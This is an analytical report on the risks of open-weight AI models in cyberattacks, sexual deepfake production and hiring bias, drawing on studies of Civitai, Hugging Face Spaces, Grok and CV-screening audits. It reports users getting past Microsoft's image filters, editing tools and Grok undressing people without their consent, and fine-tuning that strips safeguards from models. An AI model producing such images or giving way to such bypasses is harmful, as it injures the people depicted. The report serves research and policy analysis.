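Security specialists disagree about whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more overall. David Chismon of the NCSC expects it to favour attackers in the short term because defenders can't yet trust automated systems to act by themselves. Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can use openly available weights to search secretly for unknown flaws. He therefore considers GLM-5.2 a more urgent concern than Mythos, which Anthropic has restricted. But in an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed why AI had so far favoured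 defenders, partly by helping them fix large numbers of bugs.

### Why investigators see so little

When someone uses a closed model for an attack, the developer may have the requests, the model's replies and the account details. The developer can compare these with what the victim saw and publish a report. Resold access hides the customer's identity, but the requests still pass through the developer's machines.

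When an attacker runs a model on their own computer, no one else has such a record to examine. The victim sees network traffic and perhaps some malicious files, which may look much the same whether they came from GLM-5.3, Claude or a human programmer. Knowing which hacking framework the attacker used isn't enough to identify the model, because many frameworks can work with more than one.

Investigators may still find evidence that an attacker used a local model. OALABS identified the models behind the 14 break-ins from the attacker's own files, and an attacker running a local model could leave similar files. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many criminals would have to rent it, and the rental company may keep records. But investigators must first find the computer or the company.

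This makes counts of known cases misleading. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and local open-weight models in another 100. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the first group and 3% of the second, the public record will contain 30 closed-model cases and three open-weight ones. Closed models will seem ten times as popular with attackers, although both types were used equally often. Lambert's observation that closed models account for most documented attacks may therefore reflect which models' use is easier to document.

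The absence of any attributed case is also weak evidence that a model is harmless. Imagine that attackers used GLM-5.3 in either five or 50 serious attacks during its first month, and that each attack had a 2% chance of being publicly traced to the model by the end of that month. The chance of seeing no attributed cases would be

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 with five attacks, and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 with 50.

Someone who had thought the two numbers equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at about 71%. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but 50 attacks could easily have happened without any being traced to a local model. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of tracing such an attack.

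The same uncertainty limits the case for controls. A lack of traces doesn't prove that open-weight models are behind many unexplained attacks, since attacks made with other tools would also leave no trace of an open-weight model.

If attackers shut down a country's power grid or hospitals for weeks, the public would know even if nobody could identify the AI model that had helped them. The lack of such a disaster in GLM-5.3's first three months is therefore better evidence against the most extreme predictions than against a steady increase in theft, extortion and spying.

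## Measurements of models made for sexual deepfakes

People who adapt an image generator to imitate someone often publish the adapted model on a hosting platform, labelled with that person's name, so that others can download it. Researchers can therefore count these models, whereas an attacker who runs a language model at home leaves little evidence. But researchers can't see how people use the models after downloading them, so they know much more about the models than about the images made with them.

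### Counting models by their labels

A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of an identifiable person, and it need not be sexual. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count the models made for producing deepfakes. They began with Civitai, a hosting platform for image generators, where uploaders attach searchable tags to their models. In a first look, they found that models tagged "Celebrity" almost always imitated real people, so they collected every model with that tag. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, of which four in five were adapters, and together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times.

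Uploaders used the tag loosely. Over 1,000 of the models had tags that linked the person depicted to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and one account had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled about $1,500 for the whole collection, so few uploaders can have been motivated by them.

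The finding that 96% of the models target women comes from a second, smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. After dropping rarely downloaded models and plain copies of the originals, they had 15,349 left. They read the names and descriptions and judged that about 2,080 of the models imitated real people, about 2,000 of them women. The tags in the larger collection are a poorer guide because most of those models had no gender tag, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in that collection depicted a woman.

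Deepfake models made up 29% of the Flux models in the second sample and 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai generated likenesses of real people.

### What a name or a tag can't prove

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, because doing so would have created more non-consensual deepfakes. They had to infer each model's purpose from its uploader's text, which gave only patchy evidence of sexual intent. About 15% of the celebrity models had a tag describing the person as sexy, and well under 1% had an openly sexual tag. In the second sample, about 12% of the deepfake models had names that suggested sexual use, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography.

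These percentages are probably too low. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a model's purpose. The rules applied to the sample pictures on a model's page but not to what the model could produce after it was downloaded, so an uploader could comply by showing only non-sexual pictures. However, tags that look incriminating are weak evidence about any one model, because a fan may describe an actor as sexy without planning to make nude images of her.

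Like the download counts for modified language models, the 14.9 million figure doesn't show how many people used these models or what for. It also leaves out models people kept to themselves or shared in private groups. Hawkins had a possible conflict of interest, having worked during the study for Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image generators, but a second team counted the models on Civitai using a different method and got nearly the same number.

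### The same platform, counted again

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used data from the same two years but counted adapters with Civitai's "person of interest" flag instead of the celebrity tag. It found 33,804, about 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts must cover mostly the same files, so they support each other but can't be added together.

Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people. They extracted names from the file names and used three language models to find each person's full name, country, gender and occupation. They kept a result only if at least two of the models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

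A language model can identify only people with a public record, so the 8,243 people found by this method do not include private individuals. Nobody knows how many of the remaining adapters imitate a former partner or a colleague.

The team also had data on 40.6 million images. The share that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The rise shows that the platform's users mostly wanted material rated above that level. It does not show a rise in non-consensual imagery, because much of Civitai's content is anime and its rules barred sexual pictures of real people.

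Some adapter files record the captions of their training pictures, which are better evidence of the adapter's purpose than its web page. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and found at least one sexual term in about half of those with readable captions. That share includes models of fictional characters as well as real people, so it isn't a count of sexual deepfake models either.

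### What people asked a decoy to do

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics recorded what people tried to do on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where visitors run a model in a web browser without downloading anything. Some Spaces offer image-editing models, which alter a photograph the user supplies. These models need no adapter to depict a particular person, since the photograph already shows what they look like.

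The researchers asked the nine top-ranked image-editing tools as of 25 June 2026, in plain words, to undress a woman in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven tools complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. About 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests or the uploaded photographs, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan to Hugging Face that Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

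AI Forensics then set up image-editing Spaces of its own as decoys. They recorded requests but made no images, and nothing about them advertised sexual uses. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* puts the total at 1,081 requests within a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That comes to

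1,081 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 655,

or about three in five of all the requests. Women were the targets in 95% of them.

This is direct evidence of what users intended, which the studies of names and tags lack. But it isn't a representative sample of everyone who edits pictures with AI, because people refused by ChatGPT will look for a tool that accepts their requests, and one person can send dozens of requests.

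Unlike an open-weight model on a private computer, these Spaces ran through Hugging Face's own service, so the company was in a position to check them. It reportedly replied that filtering requests or scanning images across the whole platform was not technically possible. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically identified Spaces able to produce NCII, which suggests that identifying such Spaces, at least, is feasible.

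### From the developer to the user

Most people who make sexual deepfakes never handle a model's weights, because others do the technical work. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this supply chain. A developer trains a model and releases its weights, which a hosting platform distributes. Modifiers fine-tune the model for sexual content or for a particular person and upload the result, which other modifiers may change again. Someone then builds a website or app that runs the model, and the user pays a small fee and supplies a photograph. A skilled user can instead download a model and run it directly.

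Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosting platforms the bottlenecks of the chain because there are few of them and a great many users. Modifiers are harder to count. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on its site during 2024. That is twice the 221,304 public adapters that Wagner and Cetinic found there, which had accumulated over more than two years. Most of the adapters trained in 2024 were therefore never made public or were gone by January 2025. Many must have been failed attempts, but some will have been models of private people that their makers did not want to share.

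Apps have made sexual deepfakes cheaper. A USENIX study of 20 websites that undress people in photographs found an average price of $0.64 per picture. Deepfake makers on a forum that has since closed charged an average of $87.50 for a video. Comparing the two prices exaggerates the fall, because one is for a commissioned video and the other for an automated picture, but $0.64 is little enough for someone to pay on impulse.

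Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing, but apps that offer it without advertising it remain. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited apps that swap faces for supposedly ordinary purposes and found most of them unsafe. Priyadarshini (2026), in *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking*, reports that hundreds of apps posing as tools such as pet-photo editors and language tutors contained hidden sexual image generators.

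Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues found in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (2026) that skilled makers tend to gather in some online communities and unskilled users in others, and that resources and images pass between platforms. Kevin Butler, one of the researchers, hopes that tracing these exchanges will help identify perpetrators, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026).

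The evidence is weakest for apps, because outside researchers usually can't tell which model is running behind the interface. Nobody has measured what share of these services use open-weight models, so the size of the whole trade can't be used to measure the harm that open weights do.

### Do developers' choices predict which models people abuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that abuse follows from decisions a company makes before release. They consider abuse foreseeable when a developer trains a realistic generator on data that includes pornography, adds no lasting safeguards and publishes the weights. They first test this argument against the history of image generators.

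OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, kept the weights private, checked requests and images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 that August, after training it on loosely filtered web data that included pornography. The company relied on a licence and on a filter that users could switch off. Modified versions of the model became the standard tools for making NCII.

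DALL-E 2 was closed as well as filtered, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Stability AI's next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, allows a better test. Released in November 2022, it also had open weights, but the company had removed adult content from its training data. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual material linked to each generation.

| Found on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Ratio |
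|---|---|---|---|
| Images matching sexual search terms | At least 179,345 | 128 | About 1,400 |
| Modified models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 | About 200 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5 |

The first two ratios are enormous, and the third is modest. The reason is that people hardly used the 2.x models for anything. Dividing 37,075 by 0.49 gives about 75,700 non-sexual models for the first generation, and dividing 186 by 0.20 gives 930 for the second, a ratio of about 81. The factor of 200 is therefore roughly

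81 × 2.5,

where 81 reflects how much more popular the older generation was in general, and only 2.5 reflects a greater leaning towards sexual content.

How much of the reduction is due to the filter depends on why people avoided the new model. Some users wrote that they had abandoned it because it couldn't produce nudity, in which case part of the factor of 81 is also due to the filter. Others complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which has little to do with removing pornography. The true effect of filtering is a reduction by a factor of somewhere between 2.5 and 200.

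The comparison also shows that a developer can lose users by filtering, because they can keep the old model. After Stability AI made a generator that was less useful for abuse, much of the community kept using the one it had already released.

Wagner and Cetinic are more sceptical about filtering. Modifiers train adapters on their own small picture collections, which they seldom disclose, so filtering the original training data has limited effect on what they make. Experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that filtering has more effect than this, since modifiers could have taught the model the missing content and mostly didn't. But those modifiers could use an unfiltered model of similar quality instead. If every good generator were filtered, more modifiers might try to add the missing content, and only one would have to succeed and share the result.

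Flux attracted deepfake models at about four times the rate of Stable Diffusion, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to better images and cheaper fine-tuning. Neither they nor Kamachee and colleagues report how Black Forest Labs filtered Flux's training data, so the comparison doesn't settle whether poor safeguards contributed. Quality alone might explain much of what looks like their effect, because people who want convincing fakes choose the model that makes the most convincing images.

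### The evidence from video

By 2025, video generators had reached a point similar to that of image generators in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues picked ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month. They counted how often each one appeared in searches of sexual and non-sexual forums on Reddit, and did the same on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the non-sexual results. A ratio above 1 means people use the model disproportionately for sexual content.

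Alibaba's Wan 2.x stood out. On Reddit, it accounted for 40% of the results in the sexual forums and 16% in the others, a ratio of about 2.5. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the rest, a ratio of 1.04, because nearly everybody there used it to generate videos. The paper names three more models as disproportionately sexual, but none of them had a ratio above 1 on more than one measure.

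The developers' technical reports support the argument only weakly. Four of the ten mention filtering the training data. Three of these four models stayed below 1 on every measure. The fourth, Wan, did not, although its developer reported scoring all its training data for sexual content and filtering it. Of the six models whose reports don't mention filtering, three exceeded 1 on at least one measure and three did not exceed it on any. The difference is in the direction the argument predicts, but with ten models it could easily be chance. Some of the low-scoring models also had other purposes, such as restoring damaged video, so their users may never have considered making pornography with them.

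A company may also leave work out of its report, or praise work that it did badly. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details and got one short reply. They acknowledge they could not directly analyse the link between safeguards and harm. They also had to assume that models popular for sexual content in general are popular for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would have been unethical and often a crime.

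The paper concludes more broadly that company choices "predictably" shape misuse. The Stable Diffusion comparison supports this fairly well for images. For video it is still a reasonable hypothesis, and the best evidence that filtering is not a simple remedy is the popularity of a model whose developer says it used filtering.

Other safeguards have been tested even less in practice. One method for suppressing sexual content in an already trained image generator withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning in its inventors' tests. Outsiders who checked similar claims about language models found the protection weaker than claimed. None of the ten video developers reported testing whether fine-tuning would undo any protection their models had.

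Kamachee and colleagues think it is worth protecting new models even though unprotected ones are already widely available. They compare NCII to piracy. Determined people can always find a pirated film, but one review found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many makers of NCII are teenagers, who may give up at a small obstacle. The comparison works well for hosting platforms and search engines, which can make existing models harder to find. It is less persuasive for developers, because filtering a new model doesn't stop anyone from using an old one. Filtering helps mainly by not giving people a more capable model for making NCII.

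### Why an old, small model is enough

Whether open-weight models trail closed ones by four months or seven matters a lot for cyberattacks, because an exploit has to work against defences that improve over time. The size of the gap hardly matters for NCII. An image generator from 2022 that runs on a home computer can produce it, and will still be able to in ten years, because victims have no equivalent of a software patch.

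Making a sexual deepfake also takes much less skill than carrying out a cyberattack. The user can see at once whether a picture is convincing and, if it isn't, try again with no risk of setting off an alarm, whereas someone attacking a company may not know why an attempt failed. The picture doesn't have to fool an expert either, because it can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

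Earlier deepfakes mostly showed famous women, partly because the software needed a lot of footage of its subject. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that general-purpose AI models changed this in 2023, making a single photograph and an internet connection enough to target anyone. The security company ActiveFence estimated that online discussions about making NCII of private people rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023.

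An adapter trained on one private person is useless against anybody else. No single such file could cause a catastrophe of the kind developers' safety thresholds describe, and a pre-release test of a model's most dangerous abilities would probably not flag it. The harm builds up from a very large number of small acts, often by people who know the victim. Public repositories therefore give a distorted picture of who suffers. Models of actors and singers dominate there because thousands of strangers want them, while a model of somebody's ex-girlfriend interests only one person.

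### How common it is, and what it does to people

Surveys can reach the private victims whom the repository studies miss. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes, and 2.2% said someone had targeted them.

Low rates like this are hard to measure. If one respondent in a hundred ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, almost half of the reported victims would be mistakes. Surveys also miss some victims, because people can't report an image they don't know exists, and someone who makes a fake for private use has good reason to hide it from its subject.

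Surveys of school pupils produce higher numbers, but they don't measure the share who became victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of such images. Many pupils can hear about the same image, so these percentages can't be read as victimization rates.

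These surveys seldom establish which tool somebody used, and victims usually have no way of knowing. They can show that the problem is common enough to matter, but not how much of it involves open-weight models, closed services or older editing software.

Sexual images of children belong to a separate legal category, child sexual abuse material, in which consent is irrelevant. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the official American reporting line, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Those totals include kinds of exploitation other than images.

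Researchers have described the harm to victims more often than they have measured it. Victims report psychological distress, lost income and damaged reputations, and some withdraw from the internet for fear of more harassment. Wagner and Cetinic describe consequences ranging from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending heavily on the circumstances. In some families and cultures, a sexual image puts a woman in physical danger whether or not it is real.

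The motive is often control or punishment. Butler told the University of Florida that non-consensual intimate imagery is strongly linked to domestic violence. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom deepfake makers have targeted, wrote that the deeper purpose is to humiliate women who dare to speak out, Indicator reports. If that is right, better detection of fakes will be of limited help to victims, because proving that a picture is false doesn't undo the humiliation of colleagues or relatives having seen it.

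### Closed services make these images too

Two of the best-known episodes involved closed models. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post got more than 45 million views before X removed it. Journalists traced at least some of the pictures to a Telegram group whose members had been bypassing the filters on Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft then strengthened the filters.

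A small group with access to one hosted product did all this without downloading any weights. The number of people who saw the images depended on X, which played no part in making them. A count of deepfake models would not have detected any of this.

The second, larger episode began in late December 2025, when users of X asked Grok, the closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs to undress or sexualise the people in them. Kamachee and colleagues cite a researcher who counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour in January 2026. "Sexualised" is a wider category than nude, so not all of these would count as NCII, but no study of open-weight models has documented production at a rate close to this.

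Kamachee and colleagues happened to measure Grok's video generator in November, just before this. It accounted for about 13% of the results in the sexual forums they searched, and its ratio of 0.58 suggested that people used it less for sexual content than for other things. A few weeks later, Grok's image-editing feature was at the centre of the scandal. Search counts from forums are evidently a poor way to forecast abuse, which should also lower confidence in the video rankings.

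Grok is also evidence that keeping weights private isn't enough to prevent NCII. xAI deliberately allowed its video model to make sexual content, then gave the users of a huge social network an image editor with weak limits. People who had never used an adapter or a forum could make an image in seconds by replying to somebody's post. A careless closed service can be worse than an open-weight model in that it takes almost no effort to use and publishes the result where the victim's friends can see it.

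A company that runs a closed service can act against misuse for every user at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed its filters. X limited some of Grok's images after a public backlash, but Grok kept making others, so the outcome depended on what the company was willing to do. By contrast, when Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, its users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

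## Audits of hiring models and one retraining experiment

The main audits of hiring models describe no case of anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model to discriminate, and neither does the first American lawsuit to broadly target AI screening. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) lists harmful adaptations that had already happened, including a language model trained on hate speech that posted to the forum 4chan, but none involved hiring. An employer who did this would be unlikely to publish the result, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist. But employers have less need to tamper with a model than other offenders do, because they can reject people unfairly by hand.

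A screening model can be biased without anyone intending it. An employer may fine-tune a model on its own past hiring decisions and reproduce the prejudices in them, or it may use an unmodified model that carries any bias left by the developer's training. Nearly all the evidence concerns unmodified models.

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is often cited as a warning about training hiring models on past data. In 2018 the company revealed that the tool had discriminated against graduates of women's colleges, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) recount in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Amazon developed the tool in-house, so the case provides no evidence about the effect of releasing weights.

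### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a model advances 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio for women is

0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

This is below the 0.80 threshold in the "four-fifths" guideline, which American regulators adopted in 1978 as a rough sign that a selection method needs a closer look.

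A low ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the difference may be due to chance. If the model advanced 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but chance could easily produce that gap with so few applicants. Researchers can rule out differences in experience by inventing the applicants. They give the same CV two different names, such as one more common among White people and one more common among Black people, and see whether the outcome changes.

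Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the classic experiment, published in 2004, in which CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The callback rates were low, at roughly 9.7% and 6.5%, so the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, while the impact ratio was about 0.67. If the rates had been 60% and 56.8%, the gap would have been the same but the ratio would have been 0.95. A gap in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how serious a bias is without the underlying selection rates.

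### Ranking CVs by similarity

Some screening systems rank CVs by how closely they match the job description, without having a model make a decision. They use an embedding model to turn the job description and every CV into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The system then puts the CVs with the closest lists to the job description's at the top for a recruiter to read.

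Wilson and Caliskan tested three open-weight embedding models in 2024, using 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the CVs first names strongly associated with Black women, Black men, White women or White men, and always the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each combination of model and occupation, they checked whether the top 10% of CVs contained significantly more from one group than another.

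Men's names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and women's in three, while the other ten showed no significant difference. The results by race were more lopsided, with White-associated names doing better in 85% of tests and Black-associated names in 9%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

These percentages count tests rather than applicants. A model that slightly favoured White names in every occupation would score as badly as one that shut Black applicants out altogether. The researchers chose White names about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, to match the makeup of the American population. Some of the racial difference may therefore reflect a preference for common names. Black applicants with rare names would be worse off either way, but a developer trying to fix the problem would need to know the cause.

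Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, tested four other embedding models. They changed the names on the five best-ranked CVs for a job to signal a different gender or race, and the altered CV fell out of the top five 46% of the time.

The researchers also replaced names with others from the same group, introduced ten typing errors, or removed the line breaks. These changes sometimes disturbed the rankings about as much. Part of what looks like severe discrimination is therefore sensitivity to small changes in the text, which can hurt any applicant and makes the ranking a poor way to choose people.

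The models also favoured different groups. White women were the best-represented group at the top of the ranking for 37 of 77 jobs with a model from the Canadian company Cohere, while White men were the best-represented group for 56 of 77 with a model from the French company Mistral. At least two of the three models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were built on a Mistral model, which may partly explain why they favoured White men. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

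Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had three language models summarise CVs, a common use of AI in recruitment, and compared the summaries on measures such as tone and ease of reading. Changing the race suggested by a name produced a significant difference in nearly 10% of the statistical tests, compared with 1% for gender. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives these figures as shares of summaries, but each test compared averages over many summaries. Results were mixed for Cohere, where Goldfarb-Tarrant works. Its language model did best at summarising, but its embedding model had the most uneven mix of groups among its top-ranked CVs.

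### Asking a model who gets the interview

General-purpose chat models can choose between job candidates directly. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, a model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X".

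Most of the models preferred men overall, especially for better-paid jobs, but the choice of model made a large difference. Given advertisements from the same source, Mistral's Ministral chose the female candidate 1.4% of the time and Google's Gemma 2 chose her 87.3% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41.0%.

The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women exactly half the time, but the models still sorted men and women into different occupations. For Gemma, 38% of one sex's recommendations would have had to move to other occupations for both sexes to have the same distribution. For the two least segregated models, the figure was 21%. Most models also tended to recommend women for lower-paid work. The advertised pay of the jobs Llama 3.1 recommended for women was about 9% lower than for men, and with Ministral the gap was about 57%. An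 employer who checked only the overall impact ratio would not detect the differences in occupation or pay.

Gao and colleagues gave models a less forced choice by showing them one CV at a time and asking whether to offer a telephone interview, "yes" or "no". They made four pairs of CVs for each of about 6,000 entry-level American job postings. The CVs in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs each.

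The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. In most pairs it gave both candidates the same answer. In 953 it advanced only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12%.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference.

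| Model | Weights | Racial gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 2.12, favouring White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 3.01, favouring Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 1.60, favouring Black names |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 1.04, favouring Black names |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 1.04, favouring Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.70, favouring Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.67, favouring Black names |
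| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.61, favouring Black names |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 0.40, favouring Black names |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.37, favouring Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | No clear gap |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | No clear gap |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | No clear gap |

The gaps for Grok and Gemini are small enough that, with 14 models tested, they could be chance.

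The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

Estimating marginal risk requires comparing open-weight and closed models on the same applications, and this is the closest thing available to that comparison. Open-weight models had the four largest gaps in favour of Black names, but a closed model, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. With seven models of each kind, and sizes that vary widely, the results give little reason to think that openness itself makes a model more biased.

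Human employers are the other baseline. Gao and colleagues cite a large field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies that found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. Eleven of the 14 models had smaller gaps. The comparison is rough because the companies and the models may have advanced very different shares of applicants, in which case the same gap in points can mean a very different impact ratio.

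The claim that bias reversed between model generations depends on a single model from 2023. Other models of that period may have behaved differently, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a small 2023 study that found no racial or gender bias. Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers' later training changed the models' behaviour, but they didn't test the models before and after that training.

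### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains less of the results than it seems to. All six models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested came out in 2024, and most of them favoured men. Gao and colleagues, who asked a different question, found no model from 2024 or later that favoured men.

Making a model choose between two candidates magnifies a slight preference. If a model rates every man at 51 out of 100 and every equally qualified woman at 50, it will pick the man every time it has to choose one. But if it decides separately whether to interview each candidate, with a pass mark of 40, it will accept both, and the test will show no discrimination. Real recruitment can resemble either test, depending on how many applicants there are for each interview.

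Researchers vary the question in other ways. *FAIRE* (2025) has models score CVs individually and rank them against each other. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about how qualified a candidate is. A model could rate two candidates as equally qualified and still recommend one more often.

How an audit signals identity can also affect its results. "Mr." and "Ms." indicate only a person's sex, whereas a first name can also suggest age, class or region, which is why Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi avoided names. But recruiters see names on real CVs, so an audit without them may miss discrimination that real applicants face. The average result also depends on the mix of jobs in the sample, since a model may favour women for teaching and men for construction.

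Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a significantly uneven mix of groups among the top CVs for 3.7% of job postings when they examined each posting separately, and for 31% of occupations when they pooled the postings for each occupation. The researchers point out that larger samples make small imbalances easier to detect. Both analyses used the same rankings, so the higher figure does not mean the models were more biased.

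An audit's result therefore applies only to the task and instructions the model was tested with, and an employer who changes either can't rely on it. Before a release, developers can likewise test for bias in a few common uses, but they can't certify how a model will treat applicants in every screening system someone might build with it.

### Training bias out, and back in

Fine-tuning can reduce bias as well as add it. Researchers have tried for years to remove information about gender from language models so that later decisions can't depend on it. One method, adversarial censoring, trains a model alongside a second component that is trained to predict a person's gender from the model's internal signals. When it predicts correctly, the training changes the model to make gender harder to predict.

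Specialised training may also reduce bias. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general-purpose models with one built for recruitment, and concluded that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair.

But anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model could also undo such work. Henderson and colleagues tested whether someone with the weights could retrain a "censored" model to recognise gender, and whether a stronger method could prevent it.

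#### The biographies experiment

The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. They treated identifying the occupation as the legitimate task and identifying the gender as the harmful one, which they wanted to block.

Pronouns in the original biographies made the harmful task, identifying gender, too easy. Even a model that started from random weights could do it with over 90% accuracy after seeing ten examples. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", which left subtler clues in the way people write about men and women.

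Henderson and colleagues used an early form of tamper-resistant training, which imitates an adversary's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. They imitated fine-tuning that taught the model to identify gender. They also kept training the model to identify occupations, because otherwise the easiest way to block the harmful task would be to ruin the model.

To judge the result, they needed to know how much the released weights helped an adversary. They defined this as

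E = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θʳ, D)).

Here θ stands for the released weights, θʳ for random weights, D for the adversary's training examples, f for one way of fine-tuning, and M for the resulting model's score. Each term is a maximum because the adversary tries many ways of fine-tuning and keeps the best. E is therefore the best score starting from the released weights minus the best score starting from random weights, using the same data.

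Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary with 100 labelled biographies can reach 78% accuracy starting from the released weights but only 60% starting from random ones. The download adds 18 percentage points. If hardening the model cuts the first figure to 61%, the download adds only one point, and the adversary has little reason to use it. When E is zero or less, the release gives no advantage on that task.

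The simulated adversary made 50 fine-tuning attempts with different settings. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times with different samples of biographies. They also made the test harder for the defence by letting the adversary choose its settings using the same data that determined the final score.

Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect once the adversary had fine-tuned the model. With the new method, the hardened model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights did, however many examples the adversary had, so E was close to zero. The method needed to imitate only 16 steps of fine-tuning to achieve this, even though the adversary could take up to 1,000. The hardened model also remained good at identifying occupations. It learned that task from fewer examples than the ordinary model did, but the comparison was unfair because the hardened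 model had already trained on occupations.

The failure of adversarial censoring is the more useful result for hiring, because a company that downloads a "debiased" model and fine-tunes it on its own records may unintentionally bring the bias back.

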